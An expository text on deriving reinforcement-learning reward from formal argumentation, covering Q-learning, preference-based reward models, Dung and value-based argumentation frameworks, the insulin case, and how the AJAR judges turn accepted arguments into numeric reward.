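# Formal argumentation as a source of reward for learning agents

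## Reward, learned reward models and argument graphs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that provides methods for working out which arguments in a dispute can be accepted, given which ones conflict. Some researchers combine the two by writing down arguments for and against what an agent has just done, computing which can be accepted, and turning the result into a signal that trains the agent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg, takes this approach.

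When nobody can write the goal down as a formula, the more familiar approach is to learn the reward from people. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict those choices. The model's output becomes the agent's reward.

### How an agent learns from reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70°, off otherwise". The thermostat starts with an essentially random policy, which makes the room's temperature swing wildly, and improves the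 policy by trial and error.

An agent that looked only at the next reward would do badly, because many useful actions pay off late. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the Q-value, the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

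Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the room is at 64°, the heater warms it by 2° a step, the room cools by 2° a step without it, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Neither action gives an immediate reward, since 66° and 62° are both outside the band. With the heater on, the room reaches 68° one step later and a sensible policy can keep it in the band from then on, so the Q-value is 9. With the heater off, the same rewards start two steps later, so the Q-value is about 7.3. The policy is therefore to turn the heater on, since that action has the higher Q-value.

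The agent does not know these values in advance. In Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, it corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

The new state is $s'$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose all estimates start at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first time the heater takes the room from 66° to 68°, the estimate for "on at 66°" rises to 0.5. The next time it takes the room from 64° to 66°, the estimate for "on at 64°" rises to 0.225, although that step earned no reward. Value spreads backwards from rewarded states to the states that lead to them. When a problem has too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

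The reward enters this rule as a single number, $r$. The arithmetic is the same whether a thermometer, a neural network or a set of arguments supplies that number, which is why argument-based reward is technically possible. But because the rule uses only the number, the agent stores a table or a network of expected total rewards, with no record of why a given step earned what it did.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

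Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert describes it as now one part of the training that makes a raw language model usable, alongside imitation of good examples and rewards from automatic checks of, for example, mathematical answers. In RLHF, the state is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole answer $y$, and a reward model $r_\theta(x,y)$ replaces the thermostat's fixed rule, where $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights.

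To fit those weights, developers need a formula that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The penalty for a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher.

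A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. A model that scores two answers 3 and 1 makes the same prediction as one that scores them 103 and 101, so a score of 3 on its own does not measure quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

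The score also comes without a reason. The training data doesn't include one, so if one person prefers an answer because it is accurate and another because it is short, both leave the same record that the first answer was preferred. Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) start from this problem in *Argumentative Reward Learning*, an early attempt to bring argumentation into RLHF. They argue that a network trained on such labels can rely on accidental correlations because it does no explicit reasoning about the cause of a preference. The network is also hard to interpret, since it computes a single number from a very large set of weights. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to recover an explanation afterwards. They train a second model to propose features that drove a score, then test each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring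 one. Even their best explainer passed both checks less than half the time. A perfect explainer would still only identify what the network responds to, which may differ from the labellers' reasons.

When people compare stretches of behaviour rather than single answers, the standard method also assumes that they prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a case where that looks wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it; in another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so on the standard assumption people should prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge instead by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available, and found that regret predicted the human choices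 they collected better than summed reward did. A learned score therefore depends on a theory of how people choose as well as on their choices, and readers cannot tell from the score which theory was used. Outside argumentation research, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, want reward to follow explicit, auditable principles for much the same reason.

### Argumentation frameworks

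The formal tools for the alternative come mostly from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung's idea was to ignore what arguments contain and keep only the conflicts between them. An argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation that records which argument attacks which. Drawn on paper, it is a directed graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. On this basis Dung defined when arguments can stand together:

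- A set $S$ of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member of $S$ attacks a member of $S$.
- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to $S$ if $S$ attacks everything that attacks the argument. In that case $S$ defends it.
- $S$ is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set $S$ with $F(S)=S$, where $F(S)$ collects every argument acceptable with respect to $S$. For a finite graph, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying $F$ until nothing changes.

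Every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty.

Alcaraz illustrates the definitions with a graph of four arguments. The arguments could be about an agent that controls the heating in an office building and heated a meeting room one evening.

- $a$: Heating the room was right, because the room's sensor showed it below the target temperature.
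- $b$: Heating it was wasteful, because the booking list shows no meeting.
- $c$: People were in the room whatever the booking list shows, because the sensor registered movement.
- $d$: The sensor was faulty that evening, so none of its readings count.

The attacks are $b$ on $a$, $c$ on $b$, $d$ on $a$ and $d$ on $c$. Nothing attacks $d$, so the first application of $F$ yields $\{d\}$. The second adds $b$, because its only attacker is $c$ and $d$ attacks $c$. The third adds nothing, because $d$ attacks both $a$ and $c$ and nothing attacks $d$. The grounded extension is therefore $\{b,d\}$, which is also the only preferred extension. The heating was wasteful, and anyone can trace that conclusion to $b$ and to $d$'s defence of it.

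Some graphs yield no such verdict. Dung's example, the Nixon diamond, has two arguments that attack each other. Argument $e$ is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and argument $f$ is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. The grounded extension is built up from unattacked arguments, and there are none here, so it is empty. There are two preferred extensions, $\{e\}$ and $\{f\}$, because each argument defends itself by attacking its attacker. If $e$ and $f$ were added to the graph of the heating dispute, with no attacks between the two disputes, the grounded extension would still be $\{b,d\}$, but the preferred extensions would become $\{b,d,e\}$ and $\{b,d,f\}$.

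Stand-offs like this arise in ordinary debates. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same main title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, describes a medical debate in which guidelines favour one drug, a recent trial favours another, and experts disagree over whether the trial's evidence is sufficient. The two recommendations attack each other, as do the two opinions about the trial, and the opinion that the evidence is insufficient also attacks the recommendation based on the trial. The grounded extension is empty, and there are three preferred extensions. The same graph fits debates about vaccination and vegetarianism.

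If the extension is empty, the judge, which is the component that reads the agent's state, evaluates the graph and returns a reward, has no accepted arguments on which to base that reward. Alcaraz advises using preferred extensions where a graph contains mutual attacks or cycles, but such a graph may have several, and the judge then needs a rule for handling them. Ranking the values that the arguments promote can sometimes decide between these extensions.

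Being in an extension also does not make an argument true. The retrospective compares membership to a supreme court's decision, which a person may accept without believing it. If the maintenance log is wrong and the sensor worked, $\{b,d\}$ is still the correct output for the graph as drawn.

### What it takes to inspect or contest a reward

Advocates of argument-based methods often call them transparent, a word that covers at least two separate properties. A reward is *inspectable* if a person can read and check the reasons for it in a given case. It is *contestable* if an affected person can challenge it on a stated ground and the effect of a successful challenge is known.

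A score can be inspectable without being contestable, and the reverse is also possible. A company might publish every step of its scoring formula but hear no appeals. Or it might keep the formula secret but promise to cancel any score computed from the wrong person's file. People would then have a ground for challenging a score and know what a successful challenge would do, but they wouldn't know the reasons for the score.

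Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, say a contestable system needs an explanation, grounds supplied by the challenger, a way for the two sides to interact, and the ability to correct what the challenge exposed. They point out that ordinary explainability does not require the last of these. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, supports this distinction by giving people subject to certain automated decisions the right "to contest the decision", which an explanation alone would not satisfy. The paper's example is a loan system that refuses applicants with career breaks. An applicant may object to the refusal, to the reasoning behind it, or to the system as a whole for treating breaks this way. One remedy would be to rewrite the rule so that breaks for training or parental leave no longer count.

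In the heating dispute, a challenger could produce a record that the sensor passed a test that same evening. If this record is added as an argument $g$ that attacks $d$, the grounded extension changes from $\{b,d\}$ to $\{a,c,g\}$, and the heating now counts as right. Anyone can compute that effect before deciding whether to admit $g$. With a reward model, the nearest equivalent is to add new comparisons and refit the network. Because the same weights score every answer, the disputed score may change by an unknown amount, and other scores may change too. The graph can only be used to work out what follows from $g$, so people still have to decide whether to admit $g$ and whether it really attacks $d$.

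An auditor also has to know whether they are examining the *reward rule*, the *reward given in one case* or the *trained policy*. The reward rule is the general procedure, which here consists of the list of possible arguments, the attacks between them and the method for turning an extension into a number. The reward given in one case also depends on the facts of that case, so a published rule is of little help if nobody logged which arguments applied. The trained policy is what the agent does after learning, and calling the reward transparent is most likely to mislead people about this. Saulières treats explaining a policy, a sequence of behaviour and a single action as separate tasks, each with its own methods. Knowing the reward rule accomplishes none of these tasks when the policy is a neural network.

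An auditor also cannot infer the policy from the reward rule. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated mouse that earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze, which is exactly what the designer wants. In training, though, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and the mouse can learn to run to the corner instead. The paper proves that this can happen whenever mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. If total reward runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, a corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may settle on that policy. The same policy can fail badly once most mazes have the cheese elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports a similar case from a video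 game, where an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere.

As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training the agent on mazes where it falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. This changes the training situations but not the reward rule. So an open reward rule does not make the policy open, and a successful challenge to a reward does not change the agent's behaviour until someone retrains it.

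An explicit graph of arguments and a stated ranking of values might supply the reward for a learning agent, and people might find such a reward easier to inspect and contest than the score of a reward model fitted to human preferences. The computational questions are whether a judge can evaluate the graph fast enough and whether those who supply the arguments can manipulate the result. The empirical questions are what agents learn from such a reward, where the graph and the ranking come from, and whether readers' judgments of the arguments match the results of the formal rules.

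## How a ranking of values decides which arguments stand

Dung's framework gives no reason to choose between the two sides of a stand-off such as the Nixon diamond. In disputes about what to do, people often choose according to what they care about. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives the example of a debate in which one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may accept that each policy would have its intended effect and that equality and enterprise are both good, but still disagree because they rank the two values differently. Bench-Capon took from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman the idea that an argument's force depends on the audience that judges it, and extended Dung's framework to represent this.

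### Values, audiences and defeat

A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) has five parts:

$$\langle AR,\ \mathit{attacks},\ V,\ \mathit{val},\ P\rangle$$

The first two are Dung's arguments and attacks. $V$ is a set of values, such as life and property. The value map $\mathit{val}$ gives each argument the one value that accepting it would promote or defend. $P$ is a set of audiences, each of which is a ranking of the values. If audience $a$ ranks value $v$ above value $w$, one writes $v >_a w$. An attack then has to pass a test before it counts as a defeat:

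$$X \text{ defeats } Y \text{ for } a \iff X \text{ attacks } Y \text{ and not } \mathit{val}(Y) >_a \mathit{val}(X)$$

An attack therefore fails only if its target has the higher-ranked value, so an attack between two arguments that share a value succeeds. To find which arguments an audience accepts, one deletes the attacks that fail and applies Dung's definitions to the graph that remains.

Different audiences may accept different arguments from the same graph. An argument is *subjectively acceptable* if it is in a preferred extension for at least one audience, and *objectively acceptable* if it is in every preferred extension for every audience. "Objectively" here means only that the argument is accepted however the values are ranked.

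### The insulin case

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal scholars Coleman and Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out, and uses some of hers. There are four arguments:

- $A$ (life): Hal may take the insulin, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
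- $B$ (property): Hal may not take it, because that infringes Carla's property rights.
- $C$ (property): Hal does not infringe her rights if he replaces the insulin.
- $D$ (life): Hal may take it even if he is too poor to replace it, because nobody should die of poverty.

$B$ attacks $A$, $C$ attacks $B$, and $D$ attacks $C$. Without the values, $D$ defeats $C$, so $B$ stands and defeats $A$. Either strict ranking of the values changes that result.

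| Ranking | Attack that fails | Accepted arguments | Accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values ignored | none | $B, D$ | $B, D$ |
| Life above property | $B$ on $A$ | $A, B, D$ | $A, D$ |
| Property above life | $D$ on $C$ | $A, C, D$ | $A, C$ |

When life ranks first, $A$ withstands $B$ because $A$ has the higher value. When property ranks first, $C$ withstands $D$ and defeats $B$, so $A$ has no accepted attacker. Both audiences accept $A$, for different reasons, even though $A$ is rejected in the same graph without values.

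Each ranking also yields a set that contains an argument together with its attacker. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, read this as "even though y, I will accept x". Someone who ranks life first can accept that Hal infringed Carla's rights and still think he was right to do so. But nobody can act on both arguments, so Bench-Capon and colleagues treat only the *effective* arguments as recommendations for action. These are the accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed, and they are listed in the last column of the table. The life-first audience concludes that Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing, while the property-first audience concludes that he may take it but should replace it.

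Some people are uncomfortable accepting both an argument and its attacker. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) distinguishes two functions of an attack, which are to mark two pieces of information as incompatible and to serve as a move in a dispute. In that paper's view, only the second should depend on preferences, so ranking life first stops $B$ from defeating $A$ but does not make the two compatible. Anyone who computes a reward from the accepted set has to decide whether $B$ should still count against Hal.

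The verdict also depends on which arguments are in the graph. Bench-Capon adds an argument $F$ (life) that Hal endangers Carla by using her insulin. $F$ attacks $A$, and since both concern life, the attack succeeds under any ranking. $C$ attacks $F$, because Carla is safe if Hal replaces the insulin, but that attack fails when life ranks first. So $A$, an argument for saving a life, now stands only for an audience that ranks life below property. To restore $A$, Bench-Capon adds $G$, the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin, which attacks $F$. Every audience must rank fact as the highest value, since rejecting a fact because of one's preferences would be wishful thinking. With $G$ in the graph, $A$ stands under both rankings again.

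A year earlier, Bench-Capon (2002), in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, had represented the same story as a different graph of six arguments. In that graph, the argument that necessity justifies Hal fails under both rankings, and the argument that he must compensate Carla stands under both. Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it. This difference comes entirely from the choice of arguments and attacks, so an auditor who checked only the ranking would miss the reason for it.

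### When the audience has no preference

If the audience ranks neither life nor property above the other, all three attacks in the four-argument graph succeed, because under Bench-Capon's rule an attack succeeds whenever no preference protects its target. The accepted set is then $\{B,D\}$. The audience therefore rejects $A$, although it would accept $A$ under either ranking of the two values.

Whether $A$ is objectively acceptable depends on the definition. Bench-Capon and colleagues allow an audience to leave some values unranked, but they test acceptance against every complete ranking compatible with the audience's preferences. A blank ranking is compatible with putting either life or property first, so $A$ is objectively acceptable. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, which tests the theory on students, counts every partial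 ranking as a separate audience, including the blank one. Under that definition, only $D$ is objectively acceptable.

How to treat a missing ranking should depend on why it is missing. If people have not yet decided between life and property, it makes sense to test the complete rankings, because $A$ survives whatever they decide. If they have decided that the two matter equally, $B$'s attack on $A$ should succeed, because $A$'s value is not higher than $B$'s. If an operator leaves the ranking empty and the software that computes rewards treats this as indifference, the agent learns from the verdict $\{B,D\}$, which no strict ranking of the two values supports.

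### Why a strict ranking gives one answer

A complete, strict ranking also removes the problem of several preferred extensions, provided that no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that share the same value. In Bench-Capon's proof, every cycle then includes at least two values, so somewhere along it an argument with the lowest-ranked of those values attacks an argument with a higher-ranked one. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Removing all the failed attacks therefore leaves a graph with no cycles, which has only one preferred extension.

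On a finite graph without cycles, the procedure that builds the grounded extension settles every argument as accepted or defeated, so no other preferred extension is possible. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Value-based Argumentation* that the grounded and preferred extensions therefore coincide for an audience with such a graph. The designer of a judge then does not have to choose between them or find a rule for combining several extensions.

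Both conditions matter. If two arguments attack each other and the audience has not ranked their values, both attacks succeed, which creates another Nixon diamond. The 2003 paper states the theorem without requiring a complete ranking, but its proof uses the lowest value in each cycle, which may not exist under a partial ranking. Bench-Capon and colleagues later restricted the result to complete rankings.

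No ranking can break a cycle whose arguments all have the same value. Bench-Capon regards such a cycle as a sign of faulty reasoning. He likens an odd cycle to a paradox and considers an even one a dilemma that somebody should have resolved beforehand. But disputed facts also produce such cycles. Suppose we add an argument $H$, that Carla does *not* have plenty of insulin. $G$ and $H$ attack each other, and both have the value fact. If life ranks above property, there are now two preferred extensions, $\{A,B,D,G\}$ and $\{B,D,F,H\}$, and the grounded extension is only $\{B,D\}$. Whether Hal may take the insulin depends on how much Carla has in her house, and ranking life and property cannot settle that. Bench-Capon advises settling the facts before trying to persuade anyone about values.

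### Arguing over the ranking

In a VAF the ranking is an input. A person who objects to it can ask for a different one and see what would change, but the framework has no place for their reasons. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, provide one by letting arguments attack attacks. Applied to the insulin case, their construction has three levels:

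1. The first level contains $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ with their usual attacks.
2. The second contains two arguments about values. "Life outranks property" attacks the attack of $B$ on $A$, and "property outranks life" attacks the attack of $D$ on $C$. The two also attack each other.
3. The third contains an argument for each audience. The argument for the life-first audience attacks the attack of "property outranks life" on its rival, so that "life outranks property" prevails.

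With the life-first audience at the third level, the accepted arguments at the first level are again $\{A,B,D\}$. The benefit is that people can now dispute the arguments behind the ranking. Suppose a challenger argues from a law that puts the protection of life above property. If this argument attacks "property outranks life" and nothing attacks it, "life outranks property" stands even without an audience argument. Anyone can then compute that the first level yields $\{A,B,D\}$, so Hal owes Carla nothing.

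If nobody supplies an audience or any other reason to prefer one of the two second-level arguments, neither prevails. This gives two preferred extensions, one with $\{A,B,D\}$ and one with $\{A,C,D\}$ at the first level, so $A$ is in both. The grounded extension contains only $D$, since the status of the other three depends on the unsettled ranking. A plain VAF with a blank ranking gave $\{B,D\}$, so writing the disagreement into the graph changes the result.

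Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to convert the layered graph into an ordinary Dung framework. They replace each attack with a short chain that includes an explicit argument such as "$B$ defeats $A$". The argument "life outranks property" can then attack "$B$ defeats $A$" in the usual way. They prove that the original arguments keep their status under preferred extensions, so software written for Dung's framework can also evaluate disputes about values.

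The rewritten framework has a second benefit when two parties argue in turns. In earlier dialogue games for VAFs, someone defending an objectively acceptable argument still had to commit to a ranking, but here they do not. If Hal's defender answers $B$ with "life outranks property", the opponent has to reply "property outranks life" to preserve $B$'s attack. The defender can then withdraw the first answer and use $C$ against $B$. The opponent cannot use $D$ to defeat $C$, having just insisted that property outranks life, so $A$ stands without its defender having committed to a ranking.

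If the third level lists every possible audience, the number of arguments grows as the factorial of the number of values, so three values give 6 arguments, five give 120, and ten give 3,628,800. Modgil and Bench-Capon consider the full list impractical for even a moderate number of values. People can also dispute the choice of audience at a fourth level, and at further levels above it, but at some point a person or institution has to settle the matter.

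The value labels need the same scrutiny, since an argument with the wrong label may survive attacks that should defeat it. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, proposes a language for arguing about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a value. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme for constructing arguments, an argument for an action states the present circumstances, the action, the resulting circumstances, the goal this would achieve and the value that goal promotes. Opponents can then challenge the argument with seventeen standard questions. For $A$, these include whether Hal had no insulin, whether he could have survived some other way, and whether his survival promotes the value claimed for it. Another is whether the action has a side effect that demotes a different value, and $B$ is one answer to that question.

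### Several values, and how much of each

A VAF gives each argument exactly one value, but arguments often promote more than one. For example, $B$ is about property, but someone might add that taking Carla's insulin also puts her life at risk. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* defines a multi-value framework in which an attack fails only if its target promotes some value that ranks above *all* the values the attacker promotes. If $B$ promotes both property and life, then under a life-first ranking $A$ no longer has a higher value than $B$, so $B$'s attack succeeds and the accepted set is $\{B,D\}$. With property first, the accepted set is still $\{A,C,D\}$. Whether $A$ is accepted now depends on the ranking, much as it did when the separate argument $F$ was added.

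Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, instead read "life is preferred to property" as a preference between two sets of arguments, those that promote life and those that promote property. An argument may belong to both. If $C$ protects Carla's life as well as her property, the statement compares $\{A,C,D\}$ with $\{B,C\}$, and it isn't obvious how $C$ should rank. Kaci and van der Torre therefore treat such statements as defaults and derive the most likely ranking of individual arguments using rules from non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn conclusions. Their method allows an argument to promote several values, but an affected person would have to follow an extra stage of reasoning to check the result.

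A ranking also has no way to express amounts. Since an attack from the same value always succeeds, $F$ defeats $A$ even if Hal is about to die and the danger to Carla is tiny. With life above property, the slightest benefit to life outweighs the loss of a house. The quantitative framework in the same paper on people's assessments replaces the ranking with numbers:

$$\mathrm{strength}(X)=\sum_{v\in V} d_v(X)\times \mathrm{importance}(v)$$

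Here $d_v(X)$ is the degree to which argument $X$ promotes value $v$. An attack succeeds unless its target is stronger than the attacker.

Suppose life has importance 10 and property 4, and $B$ and $C$ promote property to degree 1, which gives each a strength of 4. If Hal is near death, $A$ and $D$ promote life to degree 1 and have strength 10, so the accepted set is $\{A,B,D\}$ and he need not replace the insulin. If he would merely be unwell, the degree might be 0.2 and the strength 2. The accepted set is then $\{A,C,D\}$, and he should replace it. A life-first ranking would give the same answer in both situations because it ignores the degree to which an argument promotes life.

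They also create new things to dispute. At a degree of exactly 0.4, all the strengths are equal and every attack succeeds. The result is $\{B,D\}$, so Hal may not take the insulin, although he may at 0.39 and at 0.41. A challenger can still see which attack decided the case, but the challenge may now rest on a difference of 0.01 in a number that somebody had to estimate. Being able to inspect the calculation is of limited use if nobody can justify its inputs.

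The defeat rule compares one attacker with one target, so it doesn't account for amounts that add up across arguments. If life ranks first, ten property-based objections to $A$ fail just as one does. In *Integrating Dialectical and Accrual Modes of Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon address this by applying preferences to sets of arguments, so that several can count together.

In *Audiences and Argument Strength* (2021), Bench-Capon raises a broader objection to the original theory, calling it an "over simplification" to describe audiences by their values alone. People also differ in which authorities they trust, how much risk they accept and how strongly they want to avoid losses. They may also decide the same kind of case differently on different days. Bench-Capon concludes that the strength of an argument "should be determined afresh each time a conflict arises", and suggests frameworks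 with arguments about preferences as the most promising way to do this. This is a serious difficulty for training an agent on a VAF, because training applies one ranking to thousands of situations that the people who chose it never considered.

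## Turning accepted arguments into reward

When life ranks first, the accepted arguments about Hal are $\{A,B,D\}$. A person can read that set as a verdict, but the Q-value update needs a number, and Dung's definitions do not provide one. Designers have to add a rule for converting the set into a number, and that rule can change what the agent learns even if the graph and the ranking stay the same.

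### Counting arguments for and against

Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues (2023), in *AJAR*, proposed training an agent under several judges, each responsible for one moral value. They applied the framework to energy distribution in a smart grid, for which ethicsai, the project that publishes the software, lists four values: affordability, environmental sustainability, inclusiveness and supply security. Each judge has its own graph. The designer marks some arguments as pros, meaning that the agent's action respected the value, marks others as cons, and leaves the rest neutral. After every action, the calculation has four steps:

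1. The judge selects the arguments that hold in the current situation. In an example from the documentation of AJAR, an agent has bought 15% of the energy, so an argument about buying 10% holds and one about buying 20% does not.
2. It computes the grounded extension of the graph formed by those arguments.
3. It counts the accepted pros and cons and returns

$$J=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{pros}}{\text{pros}+\text{cons}} & \text{if } \text{pros}+\text{cons}>0\\[2mm] \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

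4. An aggregation function combines the numbers from all the judges with the reward for the agent's ordinary task. The result is the $r$ in the Q-learning rule.

In Alcaraz's example of a judge for environmental sustainability, "High gas emissions" is a con, and the neutral argument "Not often activated" attacks it. If an agent runs a polluting generator often, the con is accepted and the reward is 0. If the generator seldom runs, the neutral argument defeats the con. No accepted pro or con then remains, so the reward is 1/2, which means this single attack changes the reward by half its range.

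A reward of 1/2 can also mean that no relevant argument applied in that situation, that the arguments were deadlocked, or that equal numbers of pros and cons were accepted. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs a record of the arguments as well as the reward. The software stores part of that record, namely whether each argument was in the extension at the last step and how often it has been there overall.

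The fourth step also loses information, as Chaput (2023), who helped develop AJAR, acknowledges in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*. Chaput compares two actions whose expected rewards on four moral values are (3, 4, 3.5, 3) and (5, 3, 2.5, 3). Each action is better than the other on at least one value, but both sets of rewards add up to 13.5, so an agent that received only the sum would rank them equally. Chaput proposes keeping the rewards separate and asking users to settle such dilemmas. To avoid asking every time, the system would group similar situations, such as those between 6 and 9 o'clock with 2,000 to 5,000 units of energy available, and reuse the answer.

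One reason to use argument graphs is that they could let more people help design the reward. In the talk *Using argumentation to design reward functions*, Chaput (2023) argues that lawyers, philosophers and users find a graph easier to discuss than a mathematical function. Chaput also doubts that argument graphs can express every moral value.

### A reward for Hal

AJAR uses no ranking of values, and neither its developers nor Bench-Capon computed a reward for the insulin case. As an illustration, the following calculation combines the two methods by applying AJAR's ratio to the arguments that each audience accepts. $A$, $C$ and $D$ count as pros for taking the insulin, and $B$ counts as a con.

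| Ranking | Accepted arguments | Pros | Cons | Reward for taking the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life above property | $A, B, D$ | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Property above life | $A, C, D$ | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Values ignored | $B, D$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The audience that puts property first gives Hal the highest reward for taking Carla's property. It rejects $B$, the only con, whereas the life-first audience accepts $B$ as an outweighed objection, which lowers the ratio. Whether an outweighed objection should reduce the reward is a question about values, but choosing this counting rule settles it without discussion.

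This matters even when a designer trains an agent for only one audience, because the ratio also determines how much the verdict weighs against the task reward. Suppose the designer uses the same graph, with pros and cons swapped, to evaluate the alternative of leaving the insulin alone. Leaving it then earns 1/3 from the life-first audience and 0 from the property-first audience. Suppose also that the designer adds these rewards to the task reward, which is 0.5 for leaving Carla's house undisturbed. The property-first agent then earns 1 for taking the insulin and 0.5 for leaving it, so it takes the insulin. The life-first agent earns about 0.67 for taking it and about 0.83 for leaving it, so it leaves the insulin and lets Hal fall into a coma.

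One remedy is to count only the effective arguments, those whose attacks all succeed. $B$ is not effective under either ranking, so the reward is then 1 for both audiences.

Another is to apply AJAR's first step more strictly. $C$ applies when Hal replaces the insulin and $D$ when he is too poor to do so, so they should not both hold in the same case. If Hal replaces it, only $A$, $B$ and $C$ hold, and the reward is 1 under either ranking. If he is too poor, only $A$, $B$ and $D$ hold. The reward is then still 2/3 for the life-first audience, but it is now 1/2 for the property-first audience, because $B$ defeats $A$ when $C$ is absent. This gives the rankings the effect one would expect without changing the values, the attacks or the ratio.

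The ratio is one of five conversion rules in AJAR's source code. In the table below, $p$ and $c$ are the numbers of accepted pros and cons, $p^*$ and $c^*$ are the total numbers of pros and cons in the graph (here 3 and 1), and $M$ is the largest number of accepted pros and cons the judge has counted so far, taken here as 3. The columns use the accepted sets from the four-argument graph, and the last column shows the reward when no pro or con is accepted.

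| Rule | Life first | Property first | Values ignored | None accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p/(p+c)$ | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $p/p^*-c/c^*$ | −0.33 | 1 | −0.67 | 0 |
| $(p^2-c^2)/M$ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $0.5+0.5\,p/p^*-0.5\,c/c^*$ | 0.33 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| $\min\big(1,(1+p)/(1+c)\big)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ in how they rank outcomes as well as in scale. The simple ratio gives the life-first verdict on Hal a higher reward than a case with no verdict, while the difference of shares gives it a lower one. The last rule gives 1 in every column, so an agent could not learn from it which of these outcomes is better.

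The rule with $M$ has a different problem, because $M$ grows during training. Once the judge has counted six accepted pros and cons in some other situation, the reward for $\{A,B,D\}$ falls from 1 to 0.5. To check that reward later, an auditor would need to know the value of $M$ when it was given.

### Keeping violations separate from the task

In AJAR, a good enough result on the task can compensate for a poor moral score. Alcaraz, who also worked on AJAR, accepts this for ethics but not for norms, which an agent has to obey. Alcaraz's thesis therefore introduces π-NoCCHIO, in which the arguments are about whether a norm applies and the judge reports only whether the agent violated it.

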